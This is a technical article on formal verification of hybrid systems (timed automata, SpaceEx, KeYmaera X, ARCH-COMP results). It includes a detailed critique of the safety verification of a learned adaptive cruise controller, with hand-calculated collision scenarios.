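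A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm is guaranteed to answer every instance correctly in finite time. Whether a hybrid automaton can reach a collision is undecidable in general, so no such algorithm can exist, however much computing time is available. The problem is decidable for some restricted classes of automata.

Timed automata are the best-known class for which safety can be decided, as Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved. All the variables of a timed automaton are clocks that run at rate 1, and its guards compare clocks with constants. A clock can have infinitely many values, but most differences between them have no effect. If the constants are whole numbers up to 2, a single clock has only six relevant cases: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2.

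With several clocks, the order of their fractional parts matters too, because it determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. For example, the second of two clocks will reach 1 first whether they read 0.3 and 0.7 or 0.2 and 0.9. The automaton can go through the same sequences of switches in both cases, so a program can treat them as one. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2015 survey, calls this grouping region equivalence. The grouping leaves a finite number of cases, which a program can search like an ordinary state machine.

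The number of cases still grows roughly as $n!\,K^n$ for $n$ clocks and a largest constant $K$, which is over a trillion for five clocks and constants up to 100. But the search doesn't have to store all the cases at once. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton's description, although the time may grow exponentially.

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, proved the same for a larger class, the initialized rectangular automata. In a rectangular automaton, each variable's rate of change may vary within a fixed interval, and every guard, invariant and reset gives each variable its own range. One of their examples is a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second or rises by 1 to 3 cm per second, depending on a valve. The automaton is initialized if it resets a variable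 whenever that variable's interval of rates changes. The class thus has two essential restrictions:

- No condition compares two variables whose rates differ.
- A variable whose range of rates changes gets a new value that does not depend on its old one.

The proof translates such an automaton into a timed automaton. It first replaces each variable with two, for its lowest and highest possible values. If the water level starts at 10 cm and falls at 2 to 4 cm per second, after two seconds the lower variable is at 2 cm and the upper one at 6 cm. If the system then passes a guard that requires at most 5 cm, the upper variable drops to 5 cm. The proof then rescales these variables so that each runs at rate 1 or stands still. This requires the resets, because a value carried over from a mode with a different rate would be on the wrong scale. A variable that stands still can have only finitely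 many values, so the automaton can store them in its modes, and only clocks remain.

Both restrictions are necessary. Henzinger and colleagues show that the problem becomes undecidable if a timed automaton has even one stopwatch, a variable that can pause and later resume from the same value. For example, a variable that totals how long a car's brakes have been on is a stopwatch. The problem also becomes undecidable if the automaton has one variable that runs at a constant rate other than 1 and conditions may compare that variable with the clocks.

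No algorithm can decide safety for every hybrid automaton, because hybrid automata can imitate any computer program. A machine with two counters, which can add one, subtract one and test for zero, can in principle compute anything a computer can, and no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever stop. A hybrid automaton can store a counter's value $n$ in a clock as $2^{-n}$ and add one to the counter by halving the clock's value.

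The automaton can do the halving with a variable that runs at double speed. Suppose a clock $x$ reads $c$, and $s$ seconds ago the automaton started an ordinary clock $y$ and a double-speed variable $w$ from zero. Now $y$ reads $s$ and $w$ reads $2s$. The automaton may have started them at any moment, but a guard that requires $w = x$ allows only the runs in which $2s = c$, so $y$ holds exactly half of $c$. No program can determine for every such automaton whether it reaches a given mode, because that program could also determine whether any counter machine stops, which is impossible.

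This construction depends on clocks with unlimited precision, which no real car has. A particular cruise controller may therefore still be verifiable despite undecidability, which means only that no program can give a correct answer for every automaton in the class. Mitra draws this conclusion in *Reachability analysis* for rectangular automata without the initialization condition.

Being a hybrid automaton does not by itself make a controller verifiable. The timed automaton that RTI+ learns has a single clock, which measures the time since the last event, so a program can always determine which of its states are reachable. But MOHA as a whole is far outside the classes of automata for which reachability is decidable, because Helly's law makes the follower's acceleration depend on the gap and the speeds, the boundaries between MOHA's symbols combine several variables in one inequality, and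 speeds and gaps keep their values when the mode changes.

Limiting the check to the first minute or so of driving does not make safety decidable for car following either. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that with a time limit, safety becomes decidable for rectangular automata even without initialization, provided that no rate is negative. It remains undecidable if both positive and negative rates are allowed, or if guards may compare variables. The gap between two cars can shrink and grow, so car-following models need rates of both signs and fall in the undecidable class. Even the decidable case is hard, since *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) places it in NEXPTIME, a complexity class whose hardest problems no algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

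Most tools approximate the set of reachable states rather than compute it exactly. For a rectangular automaton, a program that keeps exact sets will find any reachable collision after finitely many steps, but it may run forever if the automaton is safe. A program that over-approximates and stops after a fixed number of steps always finishes, but sometimes without an answer. Engineers usually accept this limitation because one successful safety proof is enough to make a controller useful.

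### SpaceEx

In the 1990s, HyTech became the first tool to compute reachable sets for hybrid automata. It stored sets as unions of shapes with flat faces and accepted only flows that limit the rates of change by constants. According to Lin, engineers had to oversimplify ordinary linear control systems before HyTech could check them.

SpaceEx, the program that Lin and colleagues later used for MOHA, accepts affine flows in each mode, $\dot{x} = Ax + b$, where $b$ may vary within a given range, which can represent disturbances or a leader's freely chosen acceleration. Guards, invariants and resets must be linear, so SpaceEx does not accept a guard such as $\Delta x \leq v^2/8$, which compares the gap with the distance a car needs to stop when braking at 4 m/s². It does not accept reaction delays either.

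The user describes the automaton in a graphical editor or a text file and gives the starting set in a second file. SpaceEx represents sets partly by support functions, which measure how far a set extends in a given direction. A box uses only the directions of the individual variables. Adding directions, as the extra limit on $d - v$ did above, makes the description tighter.

*SpaceEx* (2011) reports computations on hybrid systems with more than 100 variables that ran until no new situations appeared. Lin cites a system with 200 variables for which SpaceEx computed 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Neither result guarantees that SpaceEx will finish on another automaton. Lin and colleagues point out that the algorithm may keep reaching new situations without ever concluding that the system is safe, so in practice users limit its running time or the number of steps.

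### Proof with KeYmaera X

Theorem proving does not follow the system step by step. The engineer writes the system and the safety property as one logical formula, and a program helps to derive it from accepted rules. The main tool for hybrid systems is KeYmaera X, the successor of KeYmaera. Its logic, called differential dynamic logic, describes a system as a small program that can contain differential equations. For a car braking at rate $b$ towards a parked lorry at a distance $g$, the formula could be

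$$b > 0 \,\wedge\, v^2 < 2bg \;\rightarrow\; [\,\dot{g} = -v,\ \dot{v} = -b\ \&\ v \geq 0\,]\; g > 0.$$

The part before the arrow is the starting condition. The square brackets mean "after every run of", and the part after "&" acts like an invariant in an automaton, so the car brakes only until it stops. The formula means that the car never hits the lorry if it starts with $v^2 < 2bg$.

The proof uses the quantity $v^2 - 2bg$, which starts negative. Its rate of change is $2v(-b) - 2b(-v) = 0$, so it stays negative, and $g > v^2/2b \geq 0$ at every moment. For braking at 4 m/s², the condition requires a gap of more than 60.5 m at 22 m/s and more than 136.1 m at 33 m/s. The proof covers every combination of speed, gap and braking rate that meets the condition. A reachability program needs numbers for all three, and it would have to be run again for a heavier car with weaker brakes.

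The difficult step is finding a quantity like $v^2 - 2bg$. For a controller with several modes, the engineer needs a condition that holds at the start, remains true during every flow and after every switch, and rules out collisions. KeYmaera can automate much of the remaining work and accepts nonlinear equations. If the engineer fails to find a proof, the controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe but hard to prove safe.

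In *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, Vakili, Singh and colleagues used KeYmaera to prove that a cruise controller that works at all speeds, including standstill, avoids collisions. They first proved a general safety condition for any controller with similar dynamics, then showed that their more detailed design satisfies it. If the design changes, only the second part needs a new proof.

Vakili and colleagues also found practical faults in cruise controllers that other researchers had designed with KeYmaera proofs. In one, the conditions for different modes overlapped, so the car could switch rapidly between accelerations. Another was safe only if it kept an unrealistically large distance. As with the parked car that never collides, the proofs correctly showed safety but did not cover whether anyone would want to drive this way.

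Automatic tools cannot express every safety rule for cars. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) formalised a policy under which a car must respond properly once its distance to another becomes unsafe. The minimum distance depends on the squares of both speeds, and each car observes the others with a delay. They looked at nine automatic verification tools and concluded that none could express the problem. People had already proved a simplified version by hand.

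### The tools in 2026

Developers of these tools compare them every year in ARCH, a friendly competition for the verification of continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for linear dynamics includes the affine automata that SpaceEx accepts. SpaceEx was one of four participants in 2021, but only CORA and JuliaReach took part in the editions described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026). The organisers run both tools on the same machine and do not rank them. The table shows some of the 2026 results, with a dash where a tool reported none.

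| Problem | Variables | Switching | CORA (seconds) | JuliaReach (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | None | 1,193 | – |
| Randomly generated system | 5,000 | None | 26.7 | – |
| Car powertrain with play in the gears | 51 | Three modes | 227 | 0.009 |
| Spacecraft that aborts its approach after 120 minutes | 4 | Abort at a fixed time | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| The same spacecraft | 4 | Abort at any time in the first 240 minutes | 239 | – |

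The largest systems in the table never change mode. The spacecraft has only four variables, but CORA took 22 times as long when the abort could happen at any moment as when it happened at a fixed time. JuliaReach solved the fixed-time version in about a second and had no result for the other. The size records are therefore not very informative for a car-following automaton, which has few variables but can switch modes at many different moments.

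The problem closest to car following is a platoon of three vehicles that can lose radio contact. The automaton has one mode for normal driving and one for failed communication, and the tools must prove that the vehicles keep a minimum distance. When contact could fail and return at any time over 20 seconds, CORA needed 8 seconds to prove the weaker of two distance limits and 25 seconds to prove the stricter one, while JuliaReach needed 22 and 180 seconds. The stricter limit leaves less room for over-approximation, so for it CORA used time steps less than half as long and more detailed sets.

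In another version, contact repeatedly fails after 10 to 20 seconds and returns within 20 seconds, and the proof has to hold for all time. CORA completed the proof in 162 seconds. Its developers slightly enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds and checked that the system later returned to it. JuliaReach had no result.

These times depend on expert settings, since the developers can choose the step sizes and methods for each problem. Althoff and colleagues think the random systems best show how the tools perform in ordinary use, because the developers do not see them in advance. CORA solved these systems at all six sizes, from 10 to 5,000 variables, while JuliaReach solved none of the three largest. But the systems have no modes or guards, which are the main difficulty for an automaton such as MOHA.

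Other categories cover simpler and harder flows. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on piecewise constant dynamics, in which each variable's rate of change stays fixed within a mode, covers four tools and eleven problems. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics covers six tools, including KeYmaera X, CORA and JuliaReach, and seven problems, only two of which involve switching between modes.

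## Checking the learned cruise controller

MOHA's car-following laws are affine, so SpaceEx accepts its flows. The rest of the learned model needs converting, because it consists of a timed automaton, a table of k-means centres and a set of parameters for each mode, while SpaceEx reads a single file of modes, flows, invariants and guards. Lin and colleagues wrote a translator, MO2SX, which produces a configuration file with the starting conditions and a model file of about 1,500 lines that would be laborious to write by hand. According to Lin and colleagues, Mishra and Roy had used SpaceEx on a much simpler cruise controller in 2016. Engineers had designed it by hand, and it accelerated and braked at constant rates.

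The translated model describes the two cars by their positions $x_l$ and $x_f$ and their speeds $v_l$ and $v_f$. The position of each car changes at the rate of its speed, and the leader's acceleration can take any value in a fixed range. With the parameters that Lin and colleagues give for a single fitted mode, the follower's flow is

$$\dot{v}_f = 0.0425\,(v_l - v_f) + 0.0051\,(x_l - x_f - 22.37 - 0.1\,v_f).$$

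### Turning regions into guards

MOHA's event symbols depend on which centre is nearest, and SpaceEx accepts only linear guards. MO2SX can meet this requirement because the squares of the variables cancel when it compares two distances. A situation $x = (\Delta v, \Delta x, v)$ is at least as close to centre $m_i$ as to centre $m_j$ if

$$2(m_j - m_i)\cdot x \;\leq\; \lVert m_j\rVert^2 - \lVert m_i\rVert^2.$$

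Take the centres of regions a, (0.79, 57.87, 13.69), and b, (3.02, 36.13, 10.54). Their difference is (2.23, −21.74, −3.15) and their squared lengths are 3,537.0 and 1,425.6. A situation is therefore at least as close to a as to b if

$$4.46\,\Delta v - 43.48\,\Delta x - 6.30\,v \leq -2111.4.$$

For a follower at 25 m/s, 50 m behind a leader that is 5 m/s slower, the left side is −2,353.8, so the condition holds. This boundary depends far more on the gap than on the relative speed. Increasing the closing speed by 10 m/s moves it by only one metre. The boundary between a and g is more sensitive to relative speed because the centre of g has a closing speed of 9.7 m/s. The same increase moves that boundary by almost 6 m.

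In the variables of the SpaceEx model, $\Delta v$ is $v_l - v_f$, $\Delta x$ is $x_l - x_f$ and $v$ is $v_f$. Substituting these keeps the condition linear:

$$4.46\,v_l - 10.76\,v_f - 43.48\,x_l + 43.48\,x_f \leq -2111.4.$$

Region a is the set of situations that satisfy nine such inequalities, one for each of the other centres. Such a set is a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018) note in *Verification of Hybrid Systems* that programs can often compute quite efficiently how polyhedra change. Dividing a space into regions according to which centre is nearest produces a Voronoi diagram. Its outermost regions extend to infinity, so MO2SX encloses the diagram in a box.

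Lin and colleagues stress that the translation of the regions is exact. A coarser method, such as replacing each region with a box around it, would have added situations that belong to other symbols and could have caused false alarms. Only the shape of the regions is exact, however. SpaceEx still over-approximates the reachable set, and its model can switch at any instant, while MOHA on the road checks the symbol ten times per second. A car closing in at 11 m/s covers 1.1 m between checks.

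### Events that never occurred in training

The timed automaton has transitions only for events that a driver produced in the recordings. In Lin's diagram, for example, state 1 has transitions only for events d and c. The model checker tries every behaviour that the leader's limits allow, so it will reach situations where a different event comes next.

Leaving those transitions out could make the controller look safer than it is. If a state's invariant confines the system to certain regions and no guard permits a switch at their boundary, the run has to end there. SpaceEx would find no collisions beyond that point, although a real car would keep moving.

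MO2SX therefore completes the automaton. For state 1, it looks up the regions that border on d and c, and adds a transition for any region that lacks one. Only neighbouring regions need a transition, because speeds and gaps change continuously, so a car cannot skip a region. All the new transitions lead back to the initial state. Lin and colleagues describe this as a kind of recovery, in which a controller that meets something unexpected stops relying on the past and allows for any future.

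The designers chose this rule, and nothing in the driving data supports or contradicts it. They could instead have made the car brake hard after an unknown event, or keep its current control law until it recognised a situation. An unfamiliar sequence may mean that the leader is doing something dangerous, but the reset discards this information and the controller then treats the car as if it had only just begun to follow. Any SpaceEx result applies to the learned automaton and the designers' additions together.

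Lin and colleagues describe the completion only for missing symbols, but delays can be missing too. The time guards in their diagram end at 542 samples, or 54.2 seconds. A car on a quiet motorway could stay in one region for several minutes, and no transition would then match the next event. A complete translation has to extend those guards or drop their upper limits.

### The two traffic scenarios

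The check covers two kinds of traffic. The table gives the limits that Lin and colleagues set for each.

| | Highway | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed | 22 to 33 m/s | 3 to 22 m/s |
| Follower's speed | 0 to 33 m/s | 0 to 22 m/s |
| Speed of each car at the start | 22 to 33 m/s | 3 to 22 m/s |
| Gap at the start | 150 m | 150 m |
| Leader's acceleration | −4 to 0 m/s² | −4 to 0 m/s² |
| Follower's acceleration | −4 to 6 m/s² | −4 to 6 m/s² |

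The starting gap is the greatest distance at which a cruise controller's radar detects another car. The highway speeds are those at which a standard adaptive cruise control operates. Lin's thesis lists zero for both of the leader's acceleration limits in the urban scenario. The leader would then never brake, so the zeros may be a misprint.

The leader can hold its speed or brake, but it can't speed up. This makes the check easier to pass, since it leaves out a leader that accelerates, gets the follower to speed up too, and then brakes. In the highway scenario the leader also never drops below 22 m/s, so the follower never reaches the end of a traffic jam. These omissions limit the value of a proof of safety, but a finding of danger still holds, because a run that ends in a collision under narrow limits is also possible under wider ones.

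The speeds in the highway scenario are further from the training data than those in the urban scenario, although Lin and colleagues consider the urban scenario a test of how well the model generalises because the data come from highways. The fastest of MOHA's ten centres lies at 19.4 m/s, and the follower starts the highway check at 22 m/s or more. The starting gap is also unusual. It lies almost exactly on the boundary between regions e and f, so the first symbol is e or f depending on the combination of speeds. Lin omitted both events from his diagram along with other rare parts of the automaton. The check therefore starts in situations about which the model learned very little.

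### The verdict

SpaceEx did not prove the learned controller safe in either scenario. Lin and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. When discussing the experiments, they conclude only that safety "is not guaranteed", but in the abstract they make the stronger claim of having verified that the controller is not collision-free. The published version, *Safety Verification of a Data-driven Adaptive Cruise Controller* (Lin, Verwer and Dolan, 2020), keeps this claim in its abstract.

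The difference matters because a failed proof may be a false alarm. Only an actual run that ends in a collision would settle the question, and Lin and colleagues do not describe one. Readers can look for one using the parameters they published for the single mode. The arithmetic below is not in their paper.

### A collision calculated by hand

Suppose that the leader drives at a constant speed $v_l$, and let $g$ be the gap. The gap changes at the rate $g' = v_l - v_f$, so the follower's speed is $v_l - g'$ and its acceleration is $-g''$. Putting these into Helly's law gives

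$$-g'' = C_1\,g' + C_2\,\big(g - \alpha - \beta(v_l - g')\big),$$

which rearranges to

$$g'' + (C_1 + C_2\beta)\,g' + C_2\,g = C_2(\alpha + \beta v_l).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The spring pulls the gap towards its resting value $\alpha + \beta v_l$, the gap the driver wants. $C_2$ determines the stiffness of the spring and $C_1 + C_2\beta$ the friction. If the friction is too weak, the weight swings past its resting position before it settles. This happens when

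$$(C_1 + C_2\beta)^2 < 4C_2.$$

With the fitted values, the left side is 0.0018, well below the right side's 0.0204, so the gap overshoots. One full oscillation takes about 92 seconds.

Now let the leader drive at 22 m/s and let the follower start 150 m behind at 33 m/s, its top speed. The desired gap at that speed is only 25.7 m. The first term of Helly's law calls for braking at 0.47 m/s² because the follower is closing in, but the second calls for acceleration of 0.63 m/s² because the gap is so large. Together they ask the car to speed up. The speed limit prevents this, so the follower continues at 33 m/s until the two terms balance at a gap of 117 m. Only then does it begin to slow down. From that point, the solution of the equation is

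$$g(t) = 24.57 + e^{-0.0215t}\big(92.77\cos 0.0681t - 132.23\sin 0.0681t\big),$$

where $t$ is the time since braking began. It reaches zero at $t = 11.9$, almost 15 seconds after the start.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Follower's speed (m/s) | Braking under Helly's law (m/s²) | Steady braking needed to avoid contact (m/s²) | Event symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 33.0 | 0 | 0.40 | e |
| 3 | 117 | 33.0 | 0 | 0.52 | f |
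| 6 | 84 | 32.8 | 0.16 | 0.69 | f |
| 9 | 53 | 32.1 | 0.29 | 0.96 | a |
| 12 | 24 | 31.0 | 0.39 | 1.70 | i |
| 14.9 | 0 | 29.8 | 0.46 | – | c |

The follower hits the leader with a speed difference of 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h. The fifth column gives the constant braking rate that would just equalise the speeds in the distance left, calculated as the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. The law always brakes less than this, and the shortfall grows. At 12 seconds, the follower would need more than four times the braking it applies.

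The cars can collide without a high starting speed. In one example, both start at 22 m/s, with the follower 125 m further back than its target distance, so it accelerates. After about 19 seconds it is travelling at 28 m/s with a gap of 75 m, and it begins to slow down too late and too gently. Under the equation, the gap would fall 47 m below its resting value of 24.6 m, and therefore below zero, so the cars collide after 33 seconds. The follower never reaches the speed limit, so the collision does not depend on how the model enforces that limit.

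The same happens at every starting speed between 22 and 33 m/s, and behind every leader with a constant speed below about 29.7 m/s. A faster leader avoids this only because the follower's top speed limits how quickly it can close the gap. In the urban scenario, a follower that starts at 22 m/s reaches a leader travelling at 3 m/s after about 9 seconds.

The alarm is therefore real for the single law. Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that the learned controller can collide "in extreme cases", but a leader driving steadily at 80 km/h is not extreme.

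The calculation does not show whether the version with several modes would brake in time, because each mode has its own parameters and Lin and colleagues do not print them. As the gap closes in the first run, the nearest centre changes from e to f, a, g, i and finally c. A controller with several modes could brake harder in one of those regions. But until the gap shrinks to about 51 m, the car is in e, f and a, the three regions missing from Lin's diagram. Any of these changes of region that is also missing from the full automaton would send the controller back to its initial state, so the designers' rule for unknown events could affect whether the car brakes in time.

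### Why the fitted law brakes so little

Lin and colleagues also looked at the equation itself. They took the worst case to be a follower at 33 m/s that is about to hit a stationary car, and report that the law brakes at 1.68 m/s², far less than the 4 m/s² available. The parameters they print give a lower figure. With a gap of zero,

$$0.0425\times(-33) + 0.0051\times(0 - 22.37 - 0.1\times 33) = -1.53.$$

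A $\beta$ of 1 instead of 0.1 would give −1.68, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. Their conclusion holds either way.

In the paper's highway scenario, the law is even weaker. The leader never drops below 22 m/s and the speeds differ by at most 11 m/s, so the braking cannot exceed 0.60 m/s². Even if the car braked at that rate throughout, it would need 101 m to lose 11 m/s, compared with 15 m under full braking.

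Lin explains in the thesis that the recordings contain no collisions or near-collisions, so there is "no way of learning" how to avoid them. This explains the lack of emergency braking, but the run in the table doesn't require any. When the follower started to slow down, steady braking at 0.52 m/s² would have been enough, and drivers in ordinary traffic routinely brake harder than that. A second cause seems to be extrapolation, because the law was learned from traffic that was mostly slow and close together. Nothing in the fit ensures that the same four numbers will produce sensible driving at 33 m/s and a gap of 150 m.

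Stronger parameters would have prevented this collision. Helly's own values were 0.5 for $C_1$ and 0.125 for $C_2$, about 12 and 25 times the fitted ones. With Helly's values and the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the follower in the first run would come no closer than 22 m and never brake harder than 1.8 m/s². Higatani and Saleh (2021), in *An Investigation into the Appropriateness of Car-Following Models in Assessing Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a follower behind a leader that slows down gently in dense traffic. They found that the follower could no longer keep up smoothly with the leader's changes of speed when $C_1$ was 0.25 or less. The fitted $C_1$ is about a sixth of that.

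Raising the parameters can make the follower brake harder than necessary. Higatani and Saleh also simulated a car cutting in at 60 km/h. When $C_2$ was above 0.25, the follower braked at 0.3 to 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity, although the situation was not dangerous. They warn that such braking could cause rear-end collisions further back, and recommend Helly's original values.

No choice of the four parameters makes the law safe in every situation. The braking a car needs to avoid contact is $\Delta v^2/(2\Delta x)$, which grows without limit as the gap shrinks. The braking from Helly's law is a weighted sum of the speeds and the gap, so it stays bounded. At any given closing speed, the law therefore brakes too little once the gap is short enough. Higatani and Saleh also observe that controllers of this type do not model collision avoidance and cannot represent an emergency stop.

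Because the controller has an explicit structure, an engineer can trace the failure to particular numbers. The equation shows that the friction term is too small, that the large gap cancels the effect of the closing speed, and how much a change to either coefficient would help. Neither a collision in a test drive nor SpaceEx's verdict alone would show this. But the engineer still has to choose the right run to examine, and with six modes and a history of events, the calculation soon becomes too long to do by hand.

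Lin and colleagues suggest that the learning program could eventually use the unsafe runs found by a model checker as counterexamples to improve the controller. In their paper, they repaired the controller more directly by keeping the learned laws and adding a hand-written safety state that brakes fully when the leader is too close.

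## What the added braking rule proves

The safety state, which Lin calls "autobrake", is a mode in which the follower brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest its model allows. The learned controller drives while the gap is at least some threshold $S$, and the safety state takes over while the gap is at most $S$. The learned states, modes and laws are unchanged.

### Two triggers

Lin tries two thresholds, both of which grow with the follower's speed $v$:

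$$S_{\text{headway}} = h\,v, \qquad S_{\text{braking}} = \frac{v\,v_{\max}}{2a}.$$

The headway trigger keeps the follower at least $h$ seconds behind the leader. The braking-distance trigger is based on a car's stopping distance, $v^2/(2a)$. SpaceEx accepts only linear conditions, so Lin replaces one factor $v$ with the follower's top speed, $v_{\max}$. The follower never exceeds that speed, so the simplified distance is never too short, but it is often too long. On the highway, where $v_{\max}$ is 33 m/s, a follower at 22 m/s needs 60.5 m to stop, but the trigger acts at 90.8 m.

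The simplification also turns the braking distance into a headway, because $v_{\max}/(2a)$ is a fixed number of seconds, 4.1 on the highway and 2.75 in town. The two triggers therefore differ only in how many seconds of headway they use. Lin and colleagues advise against the braking-distance trigger because such long gaps lead to poor car following and traffic jams.

They give two seconds as an example of the headway trigger for highway driving but do not state the value used in the check. One of their results suggests the value was higher. In a highway run with the single-mode MOHA, the safety state comes on after about 5 seconds. Under the published limits, the gap starts at 150 m and shrinks by at most 11 m per second, so after 5 seconds it is at least 95 m, or 2.9 seconds at top speed. A two-second trigger could not act until 7.6 seconds into the run. Either the headway was closer to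 three seconds or this run started with a smaller gap.

At highway speeds, the trigger determines the following distance. Behind a leader at a steady 25 m/s, the single fitted law has a desired gap of 24.9 m, but a two-second trigger acts at 50 m. The car closes in under the law until the gap is 50 m, and then the safety state brakes fully. Each second of full braking lowers the threshold by 8 m, so the gap exceeds it again almost at once and the car resumes closing in. A car that checks the trigger ten times per second would follow its leader with repeated short bursts of hard braking. This conflict arises at any speed above 11.8 m/s, where the distance travelled in two seconds exceeds the law's desired gap.

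### The verdicts

Lin and colleagues checked MOHA with one mode and with several, and compared it with two other followers. One is a PD controller, which is a PID controller without the sum of past errors. It aims for a gap of 20 m plus the distance travelled in one second. SpaceEx cannot look up past values, so they added a small automaton that stores the previous error.

The other is a "random follower", which may accelerate at any rate between −4 and 6 m/s² and change that rate at any moment. Despite its name, the model assigns no probabilities. SpaceEx has to account for everything such a follower could do, including accelerating as hard as possible towards the leader until the trigger acts.

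The verdicts are the same for the highway and urban scenarios:

| Follower | No safety state | Headway trigger | Braking-distance trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOHA, one mode | Not shown safe | Safe | Safe |
| MOHA, several modes | Not shown safe | Safe | Safe |
| PD controller | No verdict | Safe | Safe |
| Random follower | No verdict | Safe | Safe |
| Neural network | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

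### Why any controller would pass

The result for the random follower implies all the other "safe" verdicts in the table. Lin describes this follower as an over-approximation of any controller. MOHA's acceleration is always between −4 and 6 m/s², and the random follower could have the same acceleration at every moment. Every run of MOHA with the safety state is therefore also a run of the random follower with the safety state. If the random follower never collides in such runs, neither does MOHA.

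The random follower is therefore a sound abstraction of every controller for the car. Its collisions would normally make it useless for a proof, but the safety state removes them without using any information about the controller. The proof depends on the braking rule and the limits on the two cars, so it would also hold for a MOHA learned from reckless drivers or one with shuffled parameters.

The safety verdict would also hold for a neural network if the car limited the network's commands to the same range and applied the same trigger. The random follower would then cover the network, so nobody would have to analyse its weights. Lin and colleagues trained a feed-forward network on the same task, but they only measured how well it imitates drivers, with and without the safety state. They write that their results show "clear advantages" of explainable models over black-box ones, and that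 MOHA is safer than existing controllers and neural networks. Their safety verdicts do not support this comparison.

Lin and colleagues' narrower claims are sound. The check covers the controller that would drive the car, which is MOHA together with the safety state. In the abstract of the 2020 version, they credit the headway rule for "a provably safe cruise control". They also present the safety state as a common addition to cruise controllers, not as something the program learned, and Lin concedes in the thesis that the safe model was not found fully automatically. Checking MOHA without the rule was also useful, because a developer who looked only at the imitation scores would have had no reason to add the rule.

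A detailed model of the learned controller would matter more if the braking rule were too weak to protect every follower, because the proof would then have to rely on MOHA not driving like the worst follower. The urban scenario contains such a case.

### Testing the rule by hand

The arithmetic in this part assumes a two-second headway and full braking at 4 m/s² from the moment the trigger acts. It is not from Lin and colleagues.

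On the highway, the most dangerous moment is when a follower at 33 m/s reaches the threshold behind a leader at 22 m/s. The gap is then 66 m. Equalising the speeds takes

$$\frac{(33-22)^2}{2\times 4} = 15.1 \text{ m},$$

so more than 50 m remains. Even half a second of headway would be enough, since it gives 16.5 m. The margin is large because the leader in this scenario never drives slower than 22 m/s.

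Lin and colleagues do not state how many seconds of driving the SpaceEx check covers, or whether it ran until no new situations appeared. On the highway, a short argument fills this gap:

1. The gap can shrink only while the follower is faster than the leader, and therefore faster than 22 m/s.
2. While the learned controller is driving, the gap is at least twice the follower's speed, so at such moments it is more than 44 m.
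3. If the safety state takes over at speed $v$, the gap is $2v$ at that instant and shrinks by at most $(v-22)^2/8$ afterwards. For every $v$ from 22 to 33 m/s, at least 44 m remains.

The gap therefore never falls below 44 m, however long the drive lasts and whatever the controller does between interventions.

A two-second headway is slightly too short in town. A follower at 22 m/s has 44 m when the trigger acts, but needs $19^2/8 = 45.1$ m to slow to the speed of a leader at 3 m/s. It hits the leader after 4 seconds of full braking, with a speed difference of 3 m/s. A headway of 2.1 seconds would be enough. This collision can happen within the urban limits even if the leader never brakes. It comes 9.6 seconds after the start, so if the random follower passed the urban check, either the headway was longer than two seconds or the check ended before then.

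The single-law MOHA would avoid a collision in the same situation. Starting from the same speeds and a gap of 150 m, it would slow to about 19.4 m/s by the time the trigger acted and stay about 5 m clear of the leader. The learned law contributes to safety here, but proving that it always does would require checking MOHA itself against every permitted leader.

The highway result also depends on the leader not stopping. Suppose the leader is at 22 m/s when the trigger acts, and brakes at 4 m/s² to a standstill. It travels another 60.5 m, while the follower needs 136.1 m to stop from 33 m/s. The follower therefore needs a gap of 75.6 m but has only 66 m, so it hits the stationary leader at 8.8 m/s (32 km/h). Motorway traffic does come to a stop, so a car with this rule would still need a human driver or another system to handle the end of a queue.

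The braking-distance trigger does cover a stopping leader. As in the KeYmaera X proof for the parked lorry, the key quantity is the gap $g$ minus the distance the follower needs to stop, $g - v^2/8$. When the learned controller is driving, this is never negative, because the threshold is at least the stopping distance. During full braking, with the leader at speed $u$, it changes at the rate

$$(u - v) - \frac{2v}{8}(-4) = u,$$

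which is not negative unless the leader reverses. The follower therefore always has room to stop, even if the leader halts instantly. The price is a gap of 124 m at 30 m/s.

### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

A safety proof can succeed without depending on the part the engineer meant to verify. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) studies two ways this happens. Its example is a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. A nominal controller, treated as a black box, requests an acceleration, and a safety controller approves it or brakes instead.

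Their model sets a new position for the obstacle at every step, always leaving the car enough room to stop. This condition seems fair, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The faulty safety controller approves a request if the car would not pass the obstacle during the next step, even at maximum acceleration. It does not check how fast the car will be going at the end of that step.

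Suppose the car is stationary 1 m from the obstacle, a step lasts one second and the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². Maximum acceleration would take the car exactly 1 m, so the safety controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². One second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s, and would have to brake at 16 m/s² to avoid it, so a real car would crash. But the model's condition excludes an obstacle that close, so in the model the obstacle moves further away at the next step, and KeYmaera X accepts the safety proof. Selvaraj and colleagues say that such a controller exploits a friendly environment.

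To fix this, Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition to the proof. In every situation that the proof treats as safe, the model must allow the obstacle to stay where it is. With this condition, the proof fails for the faulty controller. A corrected controller also allows for the distance needed to stop after the step. In this example, it requires a gap of 1.67 m (1 m for the step and 0.67 m for stopping), so it refuses the request. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this controller safe under the added condition.

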